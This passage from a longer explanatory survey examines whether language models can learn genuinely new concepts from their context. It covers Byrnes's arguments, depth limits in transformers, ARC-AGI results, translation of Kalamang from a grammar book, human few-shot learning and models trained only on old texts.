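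In the example above, each layer halves the remaining error, so ten layers would bring the answer within about 0.01 of 12. But a ten-layer network can take only about ten such steps before it produces a token. Full-sized language models also learn from far messier material than pairs of numbers, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only a limited part of how those models learn from context.

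### Byrnes's sealed datacentre

In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a longer context window could never give a model with fixed weights what he calls "real" continual learning, in which the learner keeps forming new ways of understanding the world and building on them. His examples include AlphaZero learning over a million games of self-play and a person learning over 20 years in a career. He wrote that no system of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a world expert without those 20 years.

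Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and has suggested that longer contexts might be enough for the learning it would need. Byrnes imagined sealing that datacentre, with a virtual world inside, for the equivalent of 100 years. If the geniuses learned as people do, they would have developed new sciences and new schools of philosophy by the time it was opened. Byrnes thinks that language models with fixed weights could not produce these, no matter how long their contexts were.

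He accepted that models might match people over one minute, since people can't build many new concepts in that time. He also accepted the work of von Oswald and colleagues as evidence that a model can imitate a small number of weight updates. But he objected to extrapolating from a minute to a century, in which each discovery depends on many earlier ones.

The sealed datacentre illustrates this view, but Byrnes's reasons for it come from a second thought experiment, about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a model's training text, then put a linear algebra textbook in its context window. Byrnes predicted that the model would be unable to answer tricky questions that go beyond the book, or to develop the subject further.

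This is a holdout test like Benson-Tilsen's test with angular momentum, but the textbook explains the concepts instead of leaving the model to form them. The model still has to take in a whole framework at once. A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another, and its eigenvectors are the vectors that keep their direction when it does. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand what a matrix is and then how it multiplies a vector. Almost every sentence in the book connects one of these ideas to another, so to a newcomer most of it is what Byrnes calls "unintelligible gobbledygook".

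A person can read such a book over several months, and each chapter changes their brain before they read the next. In a transformer, information moves forward along the text and up through the layers, but never down. If the network computes a result at layer 40 while processing one token, it can use that result for later tokens only from layer 41 upwards. It can process different parts of the text in parallel, but a chain of ideas in which each depends on the last has to fit into the available layers. Byrnes thinks linear algebra has too many such steps for one forward pass.

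Byrnes argued that the model could not get around this by writing notes as it reads, because the notes are only more text. The model would face an "extended textbook" of the book plus its own notes, and would still have to understand enough of it in one forward pass to choose the next token. He argued that a person's notes are useful because she has been learning while writing them. If she could send them back in time to herself before she began, they would not save her much work. He also expected no benefit from giving the model the notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped invent the subject.

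Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment and offered indirect evidence instead. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and people doing very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar concepts. Models also tend to do worse on large private codebases with many interlocking quirks. This evidence fits his view, but it also fits the milder view that models can learn from context, though less well than from pretraining.

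### Whether written reasoning gets round the limit

The main reply under Byrnes's post was that writing removes the limit on serial steps. Each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so all the layers can build on it. A network with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens has up to a million layers of computation in sequence. The model might slowly work out that a matrix is a way of transforming space, write that in a sentence, and then grasp the point quickly whenever it reads the sentence. Byrnes answered that a good textbook would already contain that sentence.

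The two sides agree that a model can work through a calculation in written steps, but they differ on whether this shows that it understands the concept involved. For example, multiplying the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) by the vector (1, 1) gives (3, 3), since 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 and 1×1 + 2×1 = 3. The result points in the same direction as (1, 1), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix. A model that had never seen the word "eigenvector" could check this by following a textbook definition line by line, since each step is ordinary arithmetic. Byrnes agrees that a model could in principle carry out any computation this way, however long, but says it could do so without understanding any of it.

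Byrnes's argument is stronger when the model has to decide which step to take. Someone who understands eigenvectors can see that they might help with a new problem. A model that has only just read the definition would have to recover the meaning of "eigenvector" from its context and see the connection in one forward pass, or find it by trying many possibilities in writing. How well the single pass works depends on how many layers the model needs to recover a new term's meaning. A 100-layer model that needs three layers for this has plenty left for using the concept, but one that needs 80 will struggle to combine the concept with anything else. Byrnes assumes the number is high for a subject like linear algebra, but does not measure it.

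The route through written text is also narrow. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

and usually carries much less, because most words are partly predictable from the ones before. If the vector inside the network has 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, it takes up 160,000 bits, nearly 10,000 times as many. Most of what the top layers have computed therefore never reaches the bottom layers of the next pass. It does stay in the key-value cache, where later tokens can read it, but only from the same height in the stack upwards. A narrow route need not be fatal, since people learn linear algebra through written words too. The trouble is that the reader has to unpack those words, and a person has months to do that.

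The commenter who gave the main reply also argued that, for the purpose of predicting the next token, there is not much difference in principle between updating the weights and adding to the key-value cache. There is mathematics to support this. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by a small network whose first weights are W. Let a be the output of attention without the examples, and let δ be the change that the examples make to it. Removing the examples and changing the weights by

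ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

gives exactly the same answer, because (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ). The network never computes ΔW, but its output is the same as if it had.

This shows that activations can have the same effect as a change of weights, but it is very weak evidence of understanding. Dherin and colleagues note that the result holds for any prompt, and even for an untrained network with random weights, which has understood nothing. The equivalent weight change also differs for each token, whereas ordinary training makes one change that applies to all later inputs.

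A third reply was that reinforcement learning could train a model to use its notes better. The model might learn to write explanations that its early layers can process quickly, such as analogies to things it already knows. It might also learn to try several explanations of the same idea and notice when one fails. The commenter accepted that current models are bad at this, that pretraining may not teach it, and that reinforcement learning would teach it inefficiently. But the commenter argued that human progress in mathematics was also slow and messy, and that automating AI research might not require learning this deep.

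Byrnes thinks no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within one forward pass, so no training would help. The limit on depth shows that new concepts become harder to use as they build on one another in the context, but it doesn't establish his much stronger claim. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model can build up three such concepts or three hundred.

### Representations that a model forms but cannot use

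Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, ran a much simpler experiment on the same problem. They placed unrelated words on a map, either a line of 16 or 25 words or a square grid with four or five words on each side. For the grids, they showed the model a long random walk in which each word was followed by one of its neighbours. For the lines, they showed it many pairs of neighbouring words. The model never saw the map, but could in principle reconstruct it.

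Earlier work had found that models reconstruct the map, in a sense. As the walk goes on, the vectors for neighbouring words become more alike, until the distances between vectors resemble the distances on the map. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in four models with publicly available weights, from Google's Gemma 3 family and the OLMo 2 project, and then tested whether the models could use the map.

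The models could usually continue the walk with a permissible word if they had to do so immediately. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, a few formatting tokens later, although the map was just as clear in their vectors. In a second task, the walk came before several examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two places below it on the grid. At best, the models got about 40 percent correct on the small grid. When the researchers instead gave them each word's coordinates, some of the models scored above 75 percent, so those models could often learn the rule itself.

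Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert because the network contains them but does not use them to solve the task. By the time the models reached the examples of the rule, the words' vectors encoded the map less strongly. The researchers suggest that making the new meanings available to earlier layers might help, which fits the worry about how much of a forward pass a model uses to recover them.

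They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5, which can reason in writing before they answer. These models did better, especially on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models got nearly everything right when given the coordinates. Written reasoning did not reliably help either. Removing it consistently hurt the larger Gemini model but sometimes improved the smaller one.

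These results suggest that a model can't always make later use of what it has represented in its context. The problem may not be permanent, since the models tested date from 2025 and the strongest ones now are considerably more capable. Many people would also fail the grid task without a pencil, and a model that learned to draw the map in its notes would be solving the task much as a person does.

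### Whether a model can learn how to learn

Developers could also try to train a model specifically to learn from its context. DeepMind researchers claimed some success with this in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They first had an ordinary reinforcement learning program learn many tasks by trial and error, and saved the complete record of its play on each task, from clumsy early attempts to skilled later ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records. To predict well across several rounds of play, the transformer would have to predict how the program improved. The researchers hoped it would learn the process of improvement itself and be able to apply it to new tasks with its weights fixed.

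One task, Dark Room, has an invisible goal somewhere on a 9-by-9 grid. The player starts in the centre, has 20 moves per round, and gets a reward for reaching the goal, which stays in the same place between rounds. Given a new goal, the transformer improved over successive rounds until it played nearly perfectly. It needed less experience than the program it had learned from, but its context had to be long enough to hold two to four rounds. A second transformer, trained only on expert play, mostly failed to improve.

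Sam Marks, in *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, gave a less exciting explanation. The 81 possible tasks in Dark Room differ only in where the goal is, so a transformer could succeed by going back to where an earlier round ended in a reward, or wandering if none had. Marks thought the expert-trained version failed because every round in its training data ended in success, so it couldn't learn what to do after a failure. He said he would be much more impressed if a transformer trained on Dark Room could learn from its context to do a really different task, such as collecting keys to open boxes.

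Laskin and colleagues went a little further in two experiments. In one, the player had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The transformer had trained on fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions, and it did well when tested on mostly unfamiliar ones. In the other, the transformer chose repeatedly among ten options with different chances of reward. The odd-numbered options were usually better in training and the even-numbered ones in the test, but it still found the good ones, so it had not simply memorized which options were best. But the strategy "return to wherever you found a reward" would still work fairly well in both experiments, as Marks said of the paper's tasks in general.

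Byrnes thinks this whole line of research confuses learning from a teacher with learning how to learn. A person who watches a friend take an hour to beat a video game boss may then do it in five minutes, but only because the friend has already found the boss's weak point. In his thought experiment, a transformer is shown a program learning an Atari game over a million steps. He expects the transformer to match roughly the play it was shown, but not to keep improving for another ten million steps as the program would.

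Based on this, he proposed a test in which the recording of the teacher stops well before it has finished improving, the transformer trains on that incomplete record, and the tester checks whether it overtakes the best play it saw. One commenter cited a paper in which the student seemed to have done this, but later agreed that they had misread the graph, since the student had probably trained on later and better play as well. Another pointed to *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which uses a type of network that can handle long histories with less computation. Byrnes replied that the student never does better than the teacher's play in its context in that paper's opening chart.

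Some evidence suggests that students gain something from training on records of real learning. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared such records with imitations made by adding random errors to expert play. In a version of Dark Room with safety constraints, a transformer trained on the imitations failed in unfamiliar settings, which the paper attributes to the imitations' lack of true learning dynamics. One reader of Byrnes's post trained a small network to copy a standard method for choosing among uncertain options, and reported that it kept learning until the 100th step after training on only 50. The network, which was not a transformer, carried an updated summary of its experience from each step to the next, which may be why it could continue.

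Context length also remains a practical obstacle. Marks pointed out that a transformer can learn only from experience still in its context, which is enough for a small room with a fixed goal but not for a large, unpredictable environment. He expected this kind of learning to yield tiny gains compared with ordinary training, and still did two years later. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) likewise describes the method's dependence on long histories as a bottleneck in extending it to complex tasks.

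## How well current models learn unfamiliar rules and languages

Lee (2024) wrote in *LLMs are much worse than humans at learning from experience* that language models seemed unable to learn new concepts while in use, and would be unlikely to pick up a concept from examples in the context window if it was missing from their training data. Since then, models' scores on one well-known test of this ability have risen from nearly zero to nearly perfect, but their results on other tests are mixed. A high score is weaker evidence that a model can learn new concepts if the material was partly familiar, or if the model could have reached the score another way, such as by training on similar tasks, searching through a great many possibilities, or using outside tools.

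### Grid puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Take a small made-up puzzle with three pairs:

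- The first grid has a blue ring with an empty middle, and one loose red cell. In the second grid the middle of the ring is red and the loose cell is gone.
- The next pair has a green ring and a loose yellow cell, and the middle of the ring turns yellow.
- The last pair has two rings and two loose cells. Each ring takes the colour of the loose cell in its own row, even though the other cell is closer to one of them.

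The first pair fits the rule "fill the ring with red". The second pair rules that out and suggests "fill the ring with the colour of the loose cell". With two rings, a solver might guess that each ring takes the colour of the nearest loose cell, but the third pair shows that this is wrong. The solver already knows what a ring, a row and an inside are, so the rule is a new combination of familiar concepts, the second of the four grades of newness. Vakde notes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that the training puzzles for ARC-AGI-1 contain every concept its evaluation puzzles need.

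People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 and about five minutes for one from ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The puzzles were much harder for programs. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the figure reached 53.5 percent with test-time training, which briefly adjusts a model's weights for each puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, the best contest entry of 2025 scored 24 percent at 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the best entry of 2026 scored 91.25 percent, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Large commercial models, which don't have to run on the contest's limited hardware, score higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 percent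 on ARC-AGI-2.

The Foundation itself doubts that such scores reflect learning from a few examples alone. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the training puzzles cover the likely test puzzles so densely that the model has little left to learn when given a real one. The Foundation believes something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning included the correct ARC codes for green (3) and magenta (6), although the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor ARC.

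Very small models can also solve many of the puzzles after training on puzzles alone. Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card, using only ARC puzzles without the test answers. It solved 44 percent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Faisal mentions another model trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, that reached 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2. So the grid puzzles are good evidence that models can find and apply new combinations, but weak evidence about how few examples they need.

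### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers tried to avoid similarity to existing games and left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go".

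The score measures how much a player learns per action. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, then

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

If people need 10 actions to complete a level and a model needs 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1 percent. A model that matches people scores 100 percent, and one that needs fewer actions can score slightly more. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 6 for the last. A player who completes only the first three levels, using as many actions as people do, therefore scores 6/21, or about 29 percent.

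To set the baseline, the Foundation recruited 486 members of the public and had ten of them try each game. A typical attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The Foundation calls the games fully solvable by humans because at least two of the ten finished every level, though many of the others may have given up. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out those who got stuck.

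The best models at first scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78 percent in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent later that month. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard conditions and 99.9 percent under conditions closer to how OpenAI intends the model to run.

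| Model | Standard conditions | Best listed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The columns differ mostly in how much the model can remember. Under the standard conditions, it carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the history when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions, but GPT-5.6 finished all six with the two settings on. Forgetting therefore partly explains some of the very low scores in early 2026. Memory can't explain the whole rise, though, because GPT-5.6 was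 still far behind GPT-6 Astra after its scores tripled.

Neither setup changes the model's weights during a game, so the model learns the rules in context. It also learns them from little experience. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model had understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

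Astra also invented a shorthand for its notes, a modest example of how naming a concept can shorten a description. In one game with mechanisms that grow and shrink, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record a plan for the mechanisms with colour codes 8 and 10.

The games therefore involve slightly more than new combinations. A mechanic that the player works out on level one shortens levels two to six, as an abstraction should, but unlike the concept of moral hazard, it is useless outside the game.

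### Practice, search and tools in the games

Training on similar games could explain part of the rise from 0.5 to 99.9 percent in six months. The Foundation keeps 110 of its 135 games private and designed them to differ from the public ones, so a model can't have memorized them. But a developer could train a model on thousands of invented games, and outsiders can't check whether any did. Such training might teach a model to explore well in general, which would be a gain in its ability to learn. Or it might only teach the model to expect the tricks that designers of small grid games tend to use.

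Long search is a smaller concern, though the score doesn't rule it out. Blind trial and error uses up actions, and the designers rejected any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. The winning entry in a 2025 preview contest learned which actions changed the screen, explored as much as it could, and scored 12.58 percent. But the score doesn't count thinking between actions, so a model that has guessed the rules can test thousands of plans in its reasoning before it acts. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received about $13 per game. The comparison is loose because the testers were paid for their time, not for computation, but it suggests that Astra needs less experience than a person and costs much more per action.

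Outside tools can make an even larger difference. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used software that has a model write the game's rules as a computer program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, correct it, and then use the program to plan moves. Two Claude models together scored 98.98 percent this way in July, when the best score under standard conditions was still low. However, this was on the 25 public games, which are easier, and the researchers ran a stronger model on the games where the first did badly and kept the higher score. NVIDIA (2026) similarly reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 percent to 100 percent.

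In such cases it is hard to tell how much of the learning the model did, because the people who wrote the software had already decided that a good player should form and test hypotheses. The help such software gives can also be narrow. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that with software other researchers had developed on a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another.

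More general software seems to transfer better to new games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built on an open model that runs on one graphics card without internet access. It tests guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions, then saves the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files that persist beyond the context window. It scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, with no training on the test games. Notes can evidently replace learning in the weights for a game with a handful of mechanics. Byrnes, who objected that they cannot, had linear algebra in mind, which is far more complex than any ARC game.

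ARC Prize says much the same about the limits of its test. The games are small, each has a goal for the player to find, and every action has a fixed result. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI. According to Faisal, it plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, aimed at tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones.

### Translating from a grammar book

A language contains far more to learn than a game does. *Machine Translation from One Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) tests models on Kalamang, a Papuan language with almost no presence on the web. The model gets a grammar book of about 500 pages, a word list, and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations, and must then translate new sentences between Kalamang and English in both directions.

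*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) includes the clause "Bal se sor-at na", which means "the dog ate the fish". Word by word, it is "dog", a marker that something has already happened, "fish" with an ending that marks it as the object, and "eat". A word list gives the words for "dog" and "fish", but the learner still has to find out that the object takes an ending and that the verb comes last.

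The usual score, ChrF, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. The best model in the first test scored 45.8 when translating from English into Kalamang, while a person who had studied the same materials scored 57.0. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) recounts that by early 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window could hold the whole book, had reached 59.1. The model appeared to have learned a language from its grammar book better than a person had.

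Aycock and colleagues questioned whether the grammar contributed to this result at all. They separated the book's example sentences and word pairs, which make up less than a fifth of the text, from its explanations, and gave each part separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model. They used ChrF++, a stricter score that also takes word order into account, so their figures are not comparable with those above.

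| Material in the context | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples scored slightly higher without the explanations when translating into English. The explanations appeared to add 3.6 points when translating into Kalamang, but most of that gain disappeared when the researchers labelled the parts of each example sentence as a linguist would, which brought the score for the examples alone up to 33.7. The explanations alone were better than nothing but no better than a plain word list. A small translation model trained on the example sentences came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book.

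Gemini Flash was therefore mostly matching words and patterns from examples. When it translated, it could do little with the explanations, which contained the general rules. It could sometimes use grammar in another form, and got better at telling real sentences from scrambled ones when the researchers gave it a compact list of the language's features, such as its word order, along with the example sentences. The human result has problems too. Aycock and colleagues point out that the test had only 50 short sentences in each direction, and that the human translator may have learned from some of them while taking it.

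Results from newer models are mixed. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 12.03 on Kalamang with no help, close to Gemini Flash's score two years earlier, so Kalamang is probably still almost unknown to the models. Putting sections of the grammar book in the context raised the score to 27.76, higher than any of the training methods in the study achieved. But for Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect from Switzerland, and Mandan, a Native American language, the same approach did worse than giving the model no book. The study suggests that a grammar book helps most when the model has no knowledge of the language. That could explain the result for Tuatschin, but not the one for Mandan, which the study describes as absent from the training data.

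Developers can also train models for this kind of task. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) gives a model dictionary entries, example sentences and a passage of grammar, and asks it to reason about the language step by step before translating. A high score after such training would partly reflect practice with other languages. The ability would still be useful, and linguists also get quicker at new languages after studying several.

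Even a perfect score would not show that a model had learned a new framework. Kalamang's words for dogs and fish and its ways of arranging words are new to the model, but the model already has the ideas of a noun, an object and a completed action from the other languages in its training data. So most of the task is learning new labels and combinations, though a very large number of them.

Translations are also hard to score, because a translation can share many characters with the reference and mean something else, and few Kalamang speakers are available to judge. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) avoids this problem by using formal grammars that generate matching sentences in two artificial languages. For example, the rules might set the word order as subject, verb, object in the first language and verb, subject, object in the second.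 The model gets the rules and a sentence to translate, but no example translations to copy, and a program can check whether its answer is exactly right.

CL-bench, a test from early 2026, covers a wider range of documents. Experts wrote 500 long contexts and 1,899 tasks based on them. The contexts contain material that should not have been in the models' training data, including invented rule systems, unfamiliar procedures and data with a law to discover. The best of the ten models tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent of the tasks. The material ranges from new combinations to something close to a small framework, so the test comes closer to measuring the disputed ability than the grid puzzles do. But GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, when leading models were also failing at ARC-AGI-3, so its score is a poor guide to what models can do in December 2026.

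### How quickly people learn

It is easy to overstate how well people learn from few examples, because the experiments that measure this mostly use simple concepts. In 2015 Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum showed people a single handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find the same character among 20 new drawings. People chose wrongly 4.5 percent of the time. A program that treated each character as a series of pen strokes, and was trained on other alphabets, did about as well, with an error rate of 3.3 percent. But the task only requires recognizing a new shape made of familiar strokes, which is much simpler than using a concept like moral hazard.

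People can even learn more concepts than the number of examples they see. In *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples*, Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues used four drawings of aliens to teach participants eight invented words. A "local expert" pointed at some of the aliens and said a word such as "zorp". If the expert pointed at the third and fourth aliens, and only those two had round bodies, "zorp" probably meant round.

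Four aliens are enough for eight words because each word picks out a different group. Every alien either has a feature or lacks it, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. But a learner who doesn't know what counts as having the feature can't tell a pattern from its opposite, so only half of them are useful:

2⁴⁻¹ = 8 features, and 2⁸ = 256 combinations of features

On average, participants worked out 65 percent of the words. Nearly half learned "yolm", even though it applied to all four aliens, so they never saw one it didn't describe. Participants then said which of the eight words applied to each of 30 new aliens. Those who had learned the words one at a time got all eight right for 40 percent of the aliens, compared with 20 percent for those who skipped that stage. Random guessing would get all eight right once in 256 times.

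OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, scored 76 percent on the same task when it also went through the words one at a time. This appears to be the share of single words it got right, for which guessing gives 50 percent, so it probably can't be compared directly with the human average of 40 percent. If o1's errors were independent, it would have got all eight words right in about 0.76⁸, or 11 percent, of cases. That would be well below the human average, though o1 is very old by the standards of late 2026.

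The 256 concepts are also less impressive than they sound. The eight words were labels for features that everyone could already see, such as a solid body or a dashed antenna, and the other concepts combined those features using "and" and "not". Each combination is like Benson-Tilsen's example, "red and smaller than a microwave". Participants could see their own notes throughout the session, which took about half an hour.

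None of these experiments tests whether a person can absorb a framework in one sitting, and probably no one could. Byrnes allows a reader several months for a linear algebra textbook, and the children Carey describes need well over a year to get from the first number words to the idea of counting. So it would be unfair for critics to conclude that language models can't learn new frameworks because they fail to master one in a single conversation.

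But people are slow learners in terms of time more than data. A student who reads 200 words a minute for 20 hours a week takes in at most 1.9 million words over eight weeks. That is not far beyond the million tokens that Gemini 1.5 Pro could already hold in its context window in 2024, and tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. The student spends those weeks working through problems. A model can also work through problems in its chain of thought, perhaps within minutes, but doing so doesn't change its weights.

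The student also keeps what she has learned, which helps her learn the next subject faster and sometimes understand earlier ones better. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* identifies this cumulative learning as the area where language models are still weakest. They can often learn a new task well within a context, but there is no general method for carrying the knowledge beyond it. A model that has mastered 55 unfamiliar games begins the 56th as it began the first, unless somebody saves its notes or trains it on what it did.

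## Models trained on old texts as a test of discovery

A *vintage model* is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. It can't recall an idea that none of that text contains, so if it explains something that people worked out later, it must have learned the idea from the prompt or formed it itself. This is a holdout test like the ones proposed for angular momentum and linear algebra, except that it excludes text by date.

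Telling a modern model to forget would take less computing than training one on old texts. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tests prompts which state that the model's memory ends on 31 December of some year. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such prompts don't reliably stop a model from using later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly. For example, a model told that it is early 1929 might advise against buying shares because of the coming crash, without mentioning it. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead restates famous discoveries as puzzles without the usual terminology, but a model could still recognize them, as a physicist would.

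In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis proposed a very hard version of the vintage test. A model would be trained on what people knew up to 1911, then tested on whether it could rediscover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reported that Hassabis regards this as a test of AGI. *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (虎嗅网, 2026) discusses another version, in which the text stops in 1901 and the goal is special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time.

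### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, tried something similar with a much smaller model, Machina Mirabilis. It has 3.29 billion weights and learned from about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla then trained it further on physics texts and on sample answers to physics questions. The last stage was reinforcement learning on problems that present observations nineteenth-century physics could not explain. The model has to reason about why the old theory fails, and a modern language model scored its answers. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the published description of one version, calls these problems physics contradictions.

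One of these problems was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light were a continuous wave, brighter light should give each electron more energy. In fact the colour of the light sets the energy, and the brightness affects only how many electrons come out. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light delivers its energy in packets:

K = hf − φ

where K is the most energy an escaping electron can have, h is a constant, f is the frequency of the light, and φ is the energy an electron needs to leave the metal. For sodium, φ is about 2.3 electronvolts. A packet of red light carries about 1.9, so red light releases no electrons however bright it is. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1 and releases electrons with up to 0.8.

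Hla's model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the idea of packets but omits the link between energy and frequency, which a physicist needs to predict that red light will fail to eject electrons. The idea may not have been original, since George Stokes had proposed in the 1890s that X-rays were pulses in the ether. The model usually failed. 张 describes it as producing plausible physics language, mostly by imitating old texts, with little grasp of how the phenomena fit together.

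Hla also gave the model a lot of help by supplying the observations that turned out to matter and, for general relativity, Einstein's own thought experiment about a lift. Physicists at the time had to pick these puzzles out from many others that led nowhere. The published version comes from training step 385, where the score on the physics test peaked, so that score is probably a little higher than the model would get on new problems.

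### Talkie learns a little Python

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a larger vintage model that appeared in April 2026. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. The twin did better on standard tests on average. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were about equally good at basic language understanding and arithmetic.

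Levine and colleagues then asked whether vintage models could learn to program in Python, a language that dates from 1991. They put several Python functions in the context window as examples and set problems from HumanEval, a standard programming test. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was right. If each attempt has a chance p of being right, the chance of getting credit is

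1 − (1 − p)^100

so a problem that the model gets right only once in a hundred tries still counts as solved about 63 percent of the time.

They ran this test on a series of vintage and modern models of increasing size, trained with roughly 10^19 to 10^22 operations. For comparison, a common estimate of training computation, 6 × weights × tokens, gives about 2 × 10^22 operations for talkie and about 4 × 10^20 for the first stage of Machina Mirabilis. The vintage models improved slowly but steadily over the range but remained far behind the modern ones, which had seen code in training. The chart stops at 25 percent, so even the modern models probably solved only about a quarter of the problems.

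All the vintage models' correct answers were either single-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small edits to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. With the letters numbered from 0 to 25, the two rules are

encode: (letter + 5) mod 26

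decode: (letter − 5) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26, so that counting past z starts again at a. The letter y, number 24, becomes 29 mod 26 = 3, which is d, and subtracting 5 from 3 brings it back to y. Talkie copied the encoding function and changed the plus to a minus.

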